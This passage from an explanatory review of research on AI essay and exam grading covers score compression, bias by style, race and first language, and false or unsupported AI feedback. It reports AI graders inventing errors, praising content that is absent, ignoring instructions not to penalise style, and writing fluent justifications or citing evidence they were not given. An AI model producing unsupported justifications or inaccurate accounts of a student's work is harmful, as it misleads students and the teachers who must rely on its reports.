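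### Cardiff: the same compression in bioscience

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) found even stronger compression of marks. They had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark 50 first-year bioscience essays against seven criteria. Their statistical model predicts that the AI would give about 66 to an essay that human markers gave 50, and about 67 to one they gave 80, so it would barely distinguish a weak essay from an outstanding one.

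As in the Cambridge-led test, the models were fairly consistent on repeated runs. Giving them human marks and feedback to learn from improved their results only modestly and unevenly. The study is small, and only one person marked each essay. The researchers also deliberately picked essays from across the mark range, which makes the compression of marks more visible than it would be in an ordinary class.

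Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) emphasised that ChatGPT was more generous on average than the Cardiff markers, but the models in the Cambridge-led test were slightly harsher than the examiners. A reviewer therefore can't assume that AI marks are generally too high or too low, but has good reason to doubt the marks given to the best and worst essays.

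### Durham: the task matters

Physics lecturers set several kinds of work, so AI marking of each kind can be compared within one subject. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested five models at Durham University, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if the AI and the human markers put the work in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

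| Work marked | Rank correlation with human marks, by model |
|---|---|
| University exam questions, no solution supplied | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| School and textbook questions, no solution supplied | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| The same questions with the correct solution | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Scientific plots made with code (three models) | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Short essays, no marking guidance | −0.01 to 0.15 |

The models did well at judging whether an answer was right or wrong, or whether a plot had sensible axes and labels. The results for exam, school and textbook questions may somewhat overstate the models' accuracy because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not students, wrote the answers. The models also relied heavily on the solution they were given. The average error of the combined marks was 13 percent of the available marks when the researchers supplied no solution, and 32 percent when they supplied a deliberately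 false one. In the worst cases, all five models gave zero to a fully correct answer. A teacher who uses AI to mark such questions should check the answer key before checking any marks.

The essay result reflects disagreement among the human markers as much as the AI's performance. The average rank correlation between two markers was only 0.05, so they had hardly any agreed order for the models to match.

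The researchers then showed the models example essays with their human marks. The average error of the combined marks fell from 13.4 points to 3.2, below the typical 6.8-point difference between two human markers. But the rank correlation was still only 0.03. The models' marks were now roughly in the usual range, but they barely reflected which essays were better. A company could therefore truthfully advertise that its AI grader is closer to the average human mark than human markers are to each other, even if the grader couldn't tell a good essay from a bad one.

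Durham is also a partial exception to compression. Without the examples, the models' pooled essay marks were more spread out than the human marks, with a standard deviation of 11.0 against 6.1, though some of this was because some models marked more harshly than others. With the examples, the standard deviation fell to 4.3.

### Limits and newer models

The Cambridge-led test covered one subject, and the students who volunteered their essays may not be typical. Each essay had a single official mark, so the team had to rely on older studies to judge how closely human markers would have agreed. The team also left out Google's larger models because their tighter usage limits made marking so many essays impractical. Models that are fine-tuned or given marked examples may behave differently.

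Newer models have since replaced all three. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) tested some of the newer models in November on American school essays scored from 1 to 6. Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.75 and Claude Opus 5.5 0.73, about the same as the 0.745 reported for two human raters. These results are much better than any in the Cambridge-led test, but they come from only 50 essays, and the plausible range for Fable 5.1 is 0.59 to 0.85. About 7 percent of the essays in the full sample had a human score of 5 or 6, so 50 essays would include only three or four, too few to show whether these models still undervalue the best work.

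The same study also tested 18 models that schools could run on their own computers, using 1,000 essays. All 18 gave scores in a narrower range than the human raters did, and the best reached a QWK of 0.60. Essays that human raters had given a 6 received 4.0 on average. These models also rewarded length much less than the human raters did, the opposite of what OPRAISE reported in May. Whether an AI seems to reward length too much evidently depends partly on how much the human raters reward it.

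Rangel and Davalos had more success than the Cambridge-led team in correcting compression. They used 100 human-scored essays to work out how to predict the human score from essay length and the average score of the three best models. This raised QWK to 0.76 on the remaining essays, and the share of top essays that received a 5 or 6 rose from 9 to 71 percent. But length alone, calibrated the same way, reached a QWK of 0.69, higher than any of the 18 models without calibration. Rangel and Davalos therefore advise against using length to score essays when the result matters to the student, since it can reward padding. They suggest that schools send the essays with the highest and lowest predicted scores to a person.

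## Tests of whether AI grades differ by writing style or student group

Score compression hurts strong writers regardless of group. A grader can also be biased, meaning it gives different marks to equally good work because of the writer's race, first language, phrasing or something else the rubric doesn't count. Researchers test for bias in two main ways.

### Paired tests and group comparisons

In a paired test, researchers give the AI grader the same work twice and change one thing, such as the student's name, stated background or writing style. If the marks differ by more than they would on a repeat run, the change caused the difference. The test doesn't require human marks, but the content has to stay the same. This is easy when only the name changes and much harder when the style does, because a slangy version of an argument may also be vaguer. The test also doesn't show how many marks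 real students lose, because the changes are artificial.

In a group comparison, researchers compare the machine's scores with existing human scores on real essays, separately for each group of students. If the machine scores one group 0.2 points below the human raters and another group 0.5 points below, the second group loses an extra 0.3 points. This method measures scoring differences on real work but doesn't explain them. It also treats the human scores as correct, so if human raters undervalue a group's essays and the machine gives the same low scores, the comparison shows no difference.

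A gap between two groups' average machine scores isn't evidence of bias by itself, since the groups may have had different schooling and may write differently.

### Writing style in mathematics, programming and essays

The Cambridge-led test could show only that higher AI marks correlated with more complex sentences. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) changed the style directly. They wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and essay writing. They then rewrote every answer three times, once with grammar and spelling errors, once in informal language, and once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One informal answer began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides".

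Two open models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, graded every version from 1 to 10. The prompt told them not to penalise grammar, spelling, style or informal English. They did so anyway when they graded essays:

| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
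| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six penalties were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences this large. In programming, the penalties were close to zero. In mathematics, only one was significant, Qwen's deduction of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing. This is probably because a model can check an answer such as x = 4 however the student words it, but can't check the quality of an argument in the same way.

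The model penalized slang even though the instructions ruled this out, so a teacher who writes "ignore grammar" in a prompt shouldn't assume that it will work. Many essay rubrics reward a suitable tone, so a teacher might often want such a penalty. Some of the penalty here may still be deserved, because no independent marker checked that the rewritten essays were as well argued as the originals.

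The models' scores agreed only weakly with the human scores, with correlations of 0.32 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen. The correlation was about 0.48 in programming and about zero in mathematics. These figures are weak evidence of how well the models would grade a real class, because the researchers set the human scores themselves, all between 7 and 10. Both models gave nearly every mathematics answer close to full marks. A grader that does this can pass a bias test without telling good work from bad, because it treats all styles equally.

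### Earlier grading in the same session

A grade can also depend on the scripts the model graded before it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, using 50 reports that graduate students in software engineering wrote about research papers. Grok-4.1-Fast graded each report in a new session. It also graded all 50 in a single session, where the earlier reports and grades stayed in its input. The researchers tested the single session in alphabetical order of file name and in reverse. They ran each version three times and averaged the grades.

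Both the grades and the student rankings from the continuing sessions differed significantly from those produced by independent grading. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, consistency with the independent grades was 0.37 for the alphabetical session and 0.51 for the reverse one. When the same model graded all 180 reports from the course independently several times, consistency between any two runs was at least 0.67, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't seem to explain the change.

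Zhou and colleagues also found that independent grading put more of the reports with low human grades in the bottom fifth than either of the continuing sessions did, but the difference is too small to rely on. Their percentages correspond to five of twelve reports for independent grading, and four and three for the continuing sessions.

Overall, grades in the two continuing sessions did not differ significantly. This doesn't rule out an advantage for students whose reports are graded early. A student who is early in one order is late in the other, so the gains and losses would cancel out across the class.

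Human graders also show bias. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li (2023) analysed grades from a large public university and found that graders became harsher as they worked through a batch. Wang reports that work graded later also received more negative and less polite comments. The Canvas software sorts students by surname unless the teacher changes the setting, and students with surnames from U to Z lost about 0.6 points out of 100, according to The Hechinger Report.

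Starting a new session for every script prevents earlier conversation from affecting an LLM's grades. A teacher who checks a single script and its grade can't tell whether the LLM graded it in a new session.

### Race: the ETS comparison and a later one

The best-known comparison by race comes from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which made e-rater. In 2024, ETS researchers Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang had GPT-4o score 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12, using the same six-point scoring guide as expert human raters. The Hechinger Report, which saw their unpublished draft, reported that GPT-4o gave an average score of 2.8 and the human raters 3.7. On average, GPT-4o scored White, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower than the human raters did, and Asian American students about 1.1 points lower (3.2 compared with 4.3).

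Neither the model nor the raters had information about the students' race, so the extra loss must have come from something in the writing. One possible cause is compression, where machine scores rise less than human scores as essays improve. Human raters gave 732 essays the top score of 6, and GPT-4o gave it to three. Asian American students had the highest human scores, so compression would lower their scores the most. If a machine's score rises by only 0.6 points for each point that the human score rises, a group whose human average is 0.6 points above the rest will lose an extra 0.24 points, even if the machine gives equally good essays the same score. Comparing essays with the same human score would help to separate this effect from bias against the group.

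Older scoring programs sometimes erred in the opposite direction. E-rater gave inflated scores to test-takers from China, Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong on an English-language test, possibly because some had memorised well-structured paragraphs that human raters recognised as off topic. A school therefore can't assume that a finding about one grader applies to the program that replaces it.

Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, found much less. They had GPT-4o score about 5,200 school essays. For each possible score, they gave it a sample essay and the share of essays that had received that score. Its average score for Asian and Pacific Islander students did not differ significantly from the human average. For most other groups, the differences were significant but small. Black students received lower scores than Asian students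 from both GPT-4o and the human raters. The gaps by gender, family income and English-learner status were also small.

The sample essays may have made the grading fairer, though the two studies also used different essays. Burleigh and colleagues also set a high threshold for bias, counting a difference as meaningful only if it was at least half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how far scores spread around their average). If essay scores have a standard deviation of about one point, the quarter-point loss that ETS found would fall below that threshold.

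One older test did find that a student's stated background affected scores. The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes how a researcher named Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical writing with different student profiles. The model tended to give lower scores when the profile mentioned a low income or a struggling public school.

### First language and dialect

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) ran a much larger group comparison for language learners. It used 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, with 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. The grader was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which Gayed trained further on 480 human-scored essays. It gave scores of up to 5. The public data include only the band of each essay's human score (low, medium or high), not the exact score.

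Within each band, essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored higher on average than essays by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The difference was 0.33 points for medium-band essays, 0.30 for high-band essays and 0.21 for low-band essays. It had the most effect near the boundaries between bands. Among essays that human raters had put in the high band, the model moved 48 percent of those by Japanese speakers down to medium, compared with 14 percent of those by German speakers.

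This difference was almost invisible in overall accuracy. The model chose the same band as the human raters for 79.1 percent of the Japanese speakers' essays and 76.5 percent of the German speakers'. It scored strong essays by Japanese speakers too low and middling essays by German speakers too high, and the two kinds of error produced similar totals. A company that reported only accuracy by language could have concluded that its grader was slightly better for Japanese speakers.

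Gayed couldn't establish how much of the gap was bias. The high band covers scores from 4 to 5, so if German speakers' essays were mostly near 5 and Japanese speakers' mostly near 4, different scores would be correct. The mix of languages in the 480 training essays doesn't explain the gap, because Korean and Spanish speakers wrote nearly the same number of them, yet the model scored Korean speakers low for their band and Spanish speakers high.

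In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score American school essays and, separately, predict whether each writer was a native English speaker. Its average scoring error was about 0.21 points larger for non-native than for native speakers when it correctly identified their language status, but the gap nearly disappeared when it failed to do so.

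This doesn't show that the model recognised non-native writers and then treated them differently. The non-native writers it identified presumably used more unusual phrasing, which could make an essay harder to score whoever wrote it. The model also classified only about 82 percent of the essays correctly, whereas labelling every essay "native" would have been correct for about 90 percent. Yang and colleagues found little bias by gender, and cite an earlier study in which GPT-4's scores showed no significant bias by gender or first language.

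*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* found that models often gave lower marks than human raters when they scored grammar and conventions separately. The essays with separate grammar scores were written largely by people learning English, so the harsher marking mainly affected them.

The evidence on dialect comes from tasks other than grading. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that models answered questions less accurately, and in simpler language, when the questions were in African American English instead of standard American English. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models judged the writers of tweets that had the same meaning in both dialects, and showed more bias when they saw the two versions together. If this carries over to grading, asking a model to rank essays against each other would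 be riskier than asking it to score them one by one.

### Feedback that changes with the student's stated identity

Comments can differ by student group even when there is no score. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models, the newest from 2024, to comment on 600 eighth-grade essays, then repeated the request with one added sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or a statement that the student had a learning disability.

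Feedback on the same essays varied with how the student was described. Students described as English learners got more corrections of spelling and grammar and fewer comments on evidence and reasoning. Those described as having a learning disability got more praise, simpler words and advice to write shorter sentences. Comments to students described as Black more often praised their personal experience as "powerful", while comments to those described as white focused on argument and evidence.

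To measure the shift, Tan and colleagues found the 20 words that most distinguished the comments for each description and counted how often they appeared. Among the words counted, the share typical of comments to English learners rose from 4.9 to 8.7 percent when the prompt mentioned that status. For learning disability, the corresponding share doubled from 3.3 to 6.6 percent. Some increase was inevitable, because they chose these words for being more common in those comments. When the researchers used only names associated with a race or gender, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

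Some of these changes might help students, though the study didn't measure learning. For example, a student with a learning disability may benefit from advice to split a long sentence. But a teacher who reads one friendly comment will probably find nothing wrong with it, because the problem is that it leaves out criticism another student would have received.

Gender had less consistent effects. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, told six models that an essay came from John at an all-boys school or Emily at an all-girls school. Feedback from GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B changed significantly, but feedback from Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models did not. The researchers also had the models comment twice on unaltered essays, so they could rule out random variation as the main cause. Where the feedback differed, the models tended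 to give boys more suggestions and girls more instructions.

*Fairness-aware artificial intelligence tutoring for multilingual learners* found no significant difference by first language in the length or readability of GPT's feedback. However, its statistics imply a sample of only about 32, so it could have missed a small or moderate difference.

A teacher can avoid some of these problems by leaving the student's identity out of the prompt, but that won't remove cues to it in the writing itself.

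### Bias in teachers' own grading

Replacing the AI with a teacher doesn't guarantee fair grades. David Quinn of the University of Southern California asked about 1,500 teachers to judge a second-grader's story, which had two versions. Quinn explains in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* that the versions differed only in the name of the boy's brother, which was either Dashawn, suggesting a Black family, or Connor, suggesting a white one. About 35 percent of teachers rated the Connor version at or above grade level, compared with nearly 31 percent for the Dashawn version, Education Week (2020) reported. White teachers were 8 percentage points less likely to rate the Dashawn version as on grade level, while teachers of colour showed no evidence of bias, according to The Hechinger Report.

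The difference essentially disappeared when teachers scored the same story with a rubric. The two models in the writing-style test were also given a rubric and explicitly told to ignore style, but they still penalised informal essays. The tests aren't directly comparable, since ignoring a brother's name is easier than ignoring the style of every sentence.

Other human examiners have shown no bias. In *A randomised trial of the influence of racial stereotype bias*, Asian and white students acted out the same performances in a clinical exam. Examiners gave each group an average of 3.9 on a seven-point scale for both knowledge and communication. The trial was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of 0.35 points, but it could have missed a smaller one.

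Teachers' comments can be biased in the same way as an LLM's. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers, especially white teachers, gave minority students too much praise and too little criticism, partly because they feared seeming racist. A reviewer with this bias would probably approve an AI comment that showed the same bias.

### Why reading one script at a time misses bias

Suppose the differences between an AI's scores and a teacher's have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the AI takes an extra 0.3 points, on average, from one group of students. If scores are whole numbers, this could mean that three in ten of those students lose a point. A teacher who checks one of their scripts sees a 3 where a 4 seemed right, but students outside the group often get scores like that too, so even a careful teacher can't tell from one script whether bias caused the difference.

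Averages make the bias visible because ordinary disagreements largely cancel out. The standard error, which measures how far the difference between two group averages typically strays by chance, is:

standard error = σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

σ is the standard deviation of the disagreements, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of scripts in the two groups. With σ = 1 and 200 scripts in each group, the standard error is 1 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1. A bias of 0.3 is three times as large, so an audit would usually detect it. The last column below gives the chance that an audit would find a significant difference at the usual 5 percent threshold.

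| Scripts in each group | Standard error | Chance of detecting a 0.3-point bias |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.37 | 13% |
| 50 | 0.20 | 32% |
| 200 | 0.10 | 85% |
| 800 | 0.05 | Over 99% |

A teacher with a class of 30 would usually miss the bias even after comparing every score. To detect it, a school district, exam board or software company has to combine results from many classes, and even then some groups may be too small to test reliably. For example, Gayed's 12,100 essays included only 15 low-band essays by German speakers.

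Paired tests need far fewer scripts than group comparisons because both versions of each essay have the same content. Jadhav and colleagues used only 20 pairs of essays for each change and measured Qwen's 0.30-point penalty for grammar errors with a standard error of about 0.1. A school could run such a test before buying a grader, then use a group comparison to see whether the bias affects its own students.

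For the group comparison, people have to mark the scripts without seeing the AI's scores. If they have seen them, anchoring will pull the two sets of scores together and hide part of the bias. The auditor also needs to know which group each student belongs to. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* proposes that a grader should be accurate enough for every group, about equally accurate across groups, and not systematically high or low for any of them. The study did not test these requirements by student group because its data contained no demographic information. The third requirement is essential because Gayed's grader nearly met the second and still scored East Asian speakers lower.

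An audit can reveal a bias that no reviewer would notice, but it can't identify which students lost a point because of it. If a group's grades were 0.3 points too low on average, adding 0.3 points to everyone in the group would overcompensate some students and make grades depend openly on group membership. It would be better to change the prompt or the model, repeat the audit and regrade all the affected work. Teachers would still need to read individual essays, because a grader that is fair on average can badly misjudge some of them.

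## False and unsupported comments in AI feedback

Most AI graders also write comments, and a comment can mislead a student even when the score is right. It can also reach the student before any teacher has read it. *I Built an AI Grading Tool* (Swanson, 2026) describes an example of this. Swanson, who teaches engineering, built the tool after two days of school trips left about 450 assignments ungraded. It used the assignment's instructions and rubric to draft a grade and a comment, and could return both to the student automatically. A student later told Swanson that an encouraging comment, which Swanson had neither written nor seen, had motivated him to redo a piece of work.

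In April 2026 Swanson replaced the automatic return with a review screen, where the teacher can edit, override, reject or return the AI's draft grades and comments in one pass. Swanson made the change because the student had taken the comment for a teacher's judgement when no teacher had made one. Nothing in the comment itself was wrong.

A teacher now sees every draft, but whether they correct a bad comment depends on what is wrong with it and how much of the student's work they read.

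### How a comment can fail

Some AI comments point out errors that don't exist. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, studied a statistics mock exam in Munich. Ten students correctly answered that households spend 0.3021 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of income. GPT-4's feedback described this answer as wrong and gave 30 cents as the correct figure.

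Other comments miss errors. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 grade handwritten computer graphics exams in Jeddah. One question asked students to respond to a friend's misleading advice about screen refresh rates. The model tended to give marks for correct definitions of the technical terms, even if the student never addressed the advice.

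A comment can also praise something that isn't in the student's work. PyrEval, an older, non-LLM program, checked eighth-graders' essays about roller coasters for six scientific ideas. *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives* (Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues) found that the program often marked ideas as present when students hadn't included them.

Sometimes an LLM's score contradicts its comment. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes cases in which an LLM identified the main error in a student's mathematics answer but still gave too many points. The LLM tended to be lenient when the reasoning looked plausible or the final answer was correct.

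Finally, a comment can be true but useless. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from an economics course at the University of Michigan. A student called two products "substitutes" where the rubric required "substitutes in consumption". The AI asked a general question about how the products were related, and the student could easily think the essay had already answered it. A teaching assistant added, "What kind of substitutes are they?"

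*Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) found that LLM comments mostly listed what the student had or hadn't mentioned, without diagnosing why the student had gone wrong. They were also about equally positive whatever the grade, while instructors' comments became warmer as the work improved. A student could read several accurate, friendly comments and not realise how weak the work was.

*Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) divides hallucinated feedback by whether it conflicts with the student's work, itself, or outside facts. A teacher can spot a self-contradiction from the comment alone, but has to read the student's answer to find an invented error and know the subject to find a wrong explanation. Herklotz and colleagues worry most about wrong explanations, because these sound convincing and students don't expect to be taught something false in class.

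### Fluent reasons for an unsupported score

An LLM can write a plausible explanation for almost any score. Even if it gives its reasons before the score, it can misread the student's answer and give a wrong score with a comment that supports it.

In the University of Georgia study, Mixtral treated a student's mention of a rise in temperature as evidence that the student understood how particles move. Xiaoming Zhai, one of the researchers, calls this "over-inferring". A comment praising the student's grasp of particle motion would get the physics right and match the score, so a reviewer would have to read the student's answer to see that the praise had no basis.

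The model relied on such shortcuts especially when the researchers gave it examples of graded answers without explaining the grades. A teacher who puts graded answers in a prompt as examples should therefore explain the grades.

The problem persists in models newer than Mixtral. AlGhamdi overturned five of Claude Opus 4.6's scores on three students' papers because the model had given credit for keywords without checking that the student understood the concept.

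Asking a model to justify a doubtful score isn't a reliable test either. In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026), models rated feedback and explained their ratings. In several cases they cited evidence that the researchers had not supplied.

### How often experts find errors

In three of these studies, an expert compared the AI's output with the students' work:

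| Study | Student work | Model | Items checked | Wrong or partly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herklotz and colleagues | Statistics mock exam | GPT-4 (2023 version) | 2,389 comments | 7.0% |
| AlGhamdi | Handwritten computer graphics exam | Claude Opus 4.6 | 400 comments | 5.0% |
| Lu and colleagues | Economics essays | GPT-4o | 2,100 judgements | 15.4% |

The Michigan figure covers yes-or-no judgements on whether an essay met a criterion. It belongs in the comparison because the AI wrote praise if it judged the criterion met and a suggestion otherwise, so a wrong judgement produced a wrong comment. Two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did hardly better on the same essays, getting 14.2 and 14.3 percent of the judgements wrong.

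The rates can't be used to rank the models because the tasks differed. In Munich, GPT-4 had the correct solutions to mostly short exercises, while the Michigan essays required finding an economic argument in a long text. The Munich researchers also defined errors broadly to include comments likely to confuse a beginner.

Even the low rates add up. The Jeddah exam had 20 comments per student, so a 5 percent rate means an average of one flawed comment per student. The Munich students received an average of 2.4.

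AI comments were more often faulty when the student had made a mistake. In Munich, about 11 percent of comments on incorrect answers contained an error, compared with under 3 percent of those on correct answers. In Jeddah, the figures were 7.2 percent where the student had lost marks and 2.2 percent where the student had full marks. Explaining a mistake is harder than confirming a correct answer, so the feedback is most likely to mislead the students who most need it.

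The errors were also concentrated in a few questions. In Jeddah, one drawing question accounted for 12 of the 20 flawed comments, and 2.1 percent of the comments on the other questions were flawed. In Munich, GPT-4 made no errors on 13 of the 38 questions but more than 30 on each of two others. On one of these, it kept using an old table after the exam had introduced a new one. On the other, it treated a yes-or-no variable for having children as the number of children.

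Experts can miss errors too. AlGhamdi, who taught the course, was the only judge of the Jeddah comments. In Munich, one researcher read all the comments, but a second checked only those the first had flagged, so the true error rate may be higher.

An AI grader can write an accurate comment and still give the wrong score. AlGhamdi rated 119 of the 120 comments on the Jeddah exam's analytical questions as accurate. Yet on the two parts about refresh rates, the model and AlGhamdi gave the same score to only 55 and 60 percent of answers. A teacher who checked only the comments would have left many of the mismatched scores unchanged.

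In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), judges also rejected some human-written comments, accepting only 88 percent as accurate and helpful. The researchers reread the 448 rejected on these grounds. Some were useless, such as "same comment as earlier", but others were valid corrections that were very short or concerned a problem visible only in the full essay.

### What teachers do with drafted comments

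Teachers often pass on the AI's comments without changing them. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,349 comments that an AI had drafted for 117 teachers, mostly on short answers in chemistry and computer science. The teachers sent 77.8 percent of the comments unchanged. Of the 117 teachers, 57 never edited a comment, and about a tenth edited at least two-thirds of theirs.

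Most edits shortened the comment and kept its meaning. The comments that teachers changed averaged 48 words before editing and 41 afterwards. A few edits corrected the AI. One teacher, for example, replaced congratulations with a remark that the answer was generic and incomplete.

Borchers and colleagues didn't check whether the comments were true, so it isn't clear how many false ones the teachers sent. There may have been relatively few, because the teachers had told the AI beforehand whether each answer was correct. But the edits seem to depend partly on style, because a program given only the AI's comment, without the student's answer, could predict to some extent which comments teachers would change. Invented errors are usually hard to detect without the answer, unlike length and tone.

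In *REVA* (2025), a study of programming feedback, instructors made 107 edits to the AI's comments. Of these, 55 changed the level of detail, 42 added encouragement, and 41 raised problems the AI had left out, with some edits doing more than one of these. The instructors were evidently reading the code, but these categories don't show how often they removed a false claim.

The Michigan teaching assistants overturned 11.3 percent of the AI's judgements. They said they formed their own view before looking at the AI's. The expert disagreed with 15.4 percent in a separate sample of 60 essays, so the assistants may have left some errors uncorrected, though the expert may also have been stricter. Assistants made more than four changes per essay on the first assignment and fewer than one on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer criteria, but a different group of assistants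 was using the tool by then.

Undeserved praise is the hardest error to catch. Several assistants preferred the AI to be too strict, and one said they might skip over a point the AI had wrongly approved. Students are unlikely to catch it either, because they have little reason to question praise. They revised the relevant part of their essay in 22 of 24 cases when PyrEval wrongly marked an idea as missing, but in only 15 of 67 when it wrongly marked one as present. Swanson's students likewise asked for their points back when the tool had missed work at the edge of a screenshot.

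### Effects on students' later work

An early trial, *Man vs Machine* (Chevalier, Orzech and Stankov, 2024), measured whether AI feedback helped students on their next assignment. It randomly assigned 110 economics students at a London university to feedback from a person, ChatGPT 3.5 or ChatGPT 4. Neither the students nor the lecturer who graded their next assignment knew the source of the feedback.

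Among students who opened their feedback, those with comments from ChatGPT 3.5 scored 0.26 standard deviations lower on later work than those with human comments. The evidence for this gap is weak because the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. Students with comments from ChatGPT 4 did about as well as those with human comments. Both models are now obsolete, so we can't infer much about current models from these results.

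In the trial, researchers gave the models only the text of each assignment, without its tables. If a student described a figure in a table, both models assumed the table contained it and commented accordingly. A person reviewed all the feedback before students received it and judged none of it inappropriate or harmful. That review was meant to prevent harm, so it could easily have let through comments that were merely unsupported or unhelpful.

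The Michigan study was also a randomised trial, with 354 students. Those whose teaching assistants had AI suggestions improved their drafts by 23 percentage points on average, compared with 17 for the others. But GPT-4o scored the drafts using the same procedure that had produced the suggestions, so part of the gain may come from students adapting to how the AI applied the rubric. The two groups did about equally well on a later quiz, which people graded without knowing who had received AI-assisted feedback.

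### Why checking takes so long, and what helps

Drafting comments with AI saves less time than it seems to, because most of the work of giving feedback is reading. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, gives the example of an instructor who reads 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words of feedback on each, for a total of 75,000 words read and 10,000 written. If an AI writes the comments and the instructor checks them properly, the instructor still reads all the essays, plus 10,000 words of comments. Reading is faster than writing, so this saves some time. But if the AI writes three times as much as a person, as it did at the low end of the Cambridge-led test, the instructor has 30,000 words of comments to check.

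A false comment may also take a teacher longer to deal with than no comment, because the teacher has to understand the claim and check it against the essay before writing the correct comment. Claims that something is missing are especially slow to check because the teacher has to search the whole essay.

In Michigan, the assistants took about as long to grade with AI suggestions as without them, but gave more and longer feedback with them. The expert who checked the AI's judgements needed more than 13 hours for 60 essays, or about 13 minutes each, without writing any comments for students.

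The Michigan software has several features meant to make checking easier. It ties each comment to one criterion and highlights the sentences the AI based its judgement on. Clicking a comment takes the assistant to those sentences. The box for the final comment stays empty until the assistant inserts a suggestion or writes something, so no AI comment reaches a student by default. The trial tested all these features together, so it can't show which helped.

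Having the AI quote the relevant passage is most useful for checking praise. If a comment says that the student explained why a tax raises prices, the teacher can read the quoted sentence and see whether it gives that explanation. Ordinary software could also reject a quotation that doesn't appear in the essay. A quotation is less helpful when the AI says that something is missing, because the AI may have overlooked the relevant passage.

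Teachers could also check comments question by question instead of student by student. In the Munich exam, each of the two worst questions had wrong comments for at least 30 of about 70 students. A teacher who read five randomly chosen comments on each question would have had about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one wrong comment for each of those two. This would have meant reading 190 comments for the whole exam instead of 2,389. After finding a wrong comment, the teacher could have corrected the prompt and regenerated all the comments on that question. Such a check would probably miss isolated made-up details, like the birds and fish that GPT-4 added to a question about owners of dogs and cats.

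## The Greek experiment on whether teachers correct a wrong AI grade

Nobody had checked which AI-drafted comments were wrong, so the teachers who sent most of them unchanged may have approved many errors or very few. An experiment can avoid this problem by planting an error and measuring how much of it teachers correct. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026). Every teacher saw a student's exercise with a grade that was wrong by three points out of ten. The researchers told about half of the teachers that a colleague had given the grade and told the rest that an AI had.

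When a grade was too low, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought an AI had given the grade. The AI label made a fairly small difference, although news coverage has concentrated on this result. Under either label, teachers left close to half of the error or more uncorrected, even though the correct grade was easy to work out.

### An error that arithmetic could reveal

The researchers invited teachers through school e-mail lists, regional school boards and professional forums, and gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own field (mathematics, science, Ancient Greek or Modern Greek). It had five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10. The teacher entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

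The fair grade was 8 in the harsh case, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient case, where one was. Each correct answer was evidently worth two points, so no number of correct answers could have earned exactly 5. A computer randomly assigned each teacher to one of the four combinations of case and label.

No AI graded the work. The researchers designed the exercises with a panel of educators and other specialists and checked that the errors resembled ChatGPT-4o's. Within each case, all teachers of the same subject saw the same work and the same grade of 5, so any difference in results between the two labels must come from the label or from chance.

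The main outcome was the grading fairness gap, which is the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one:

grading fairness gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

If the work deserves an 8 and the AI gives it a 5, a teacher who gives it a 7 has a gap of 1, and a teacher who keeps the 5 has a gap of 3.

| | Harsh case (fair grade 8) | Lenient case (fair grade 2) |
|---|---|---|
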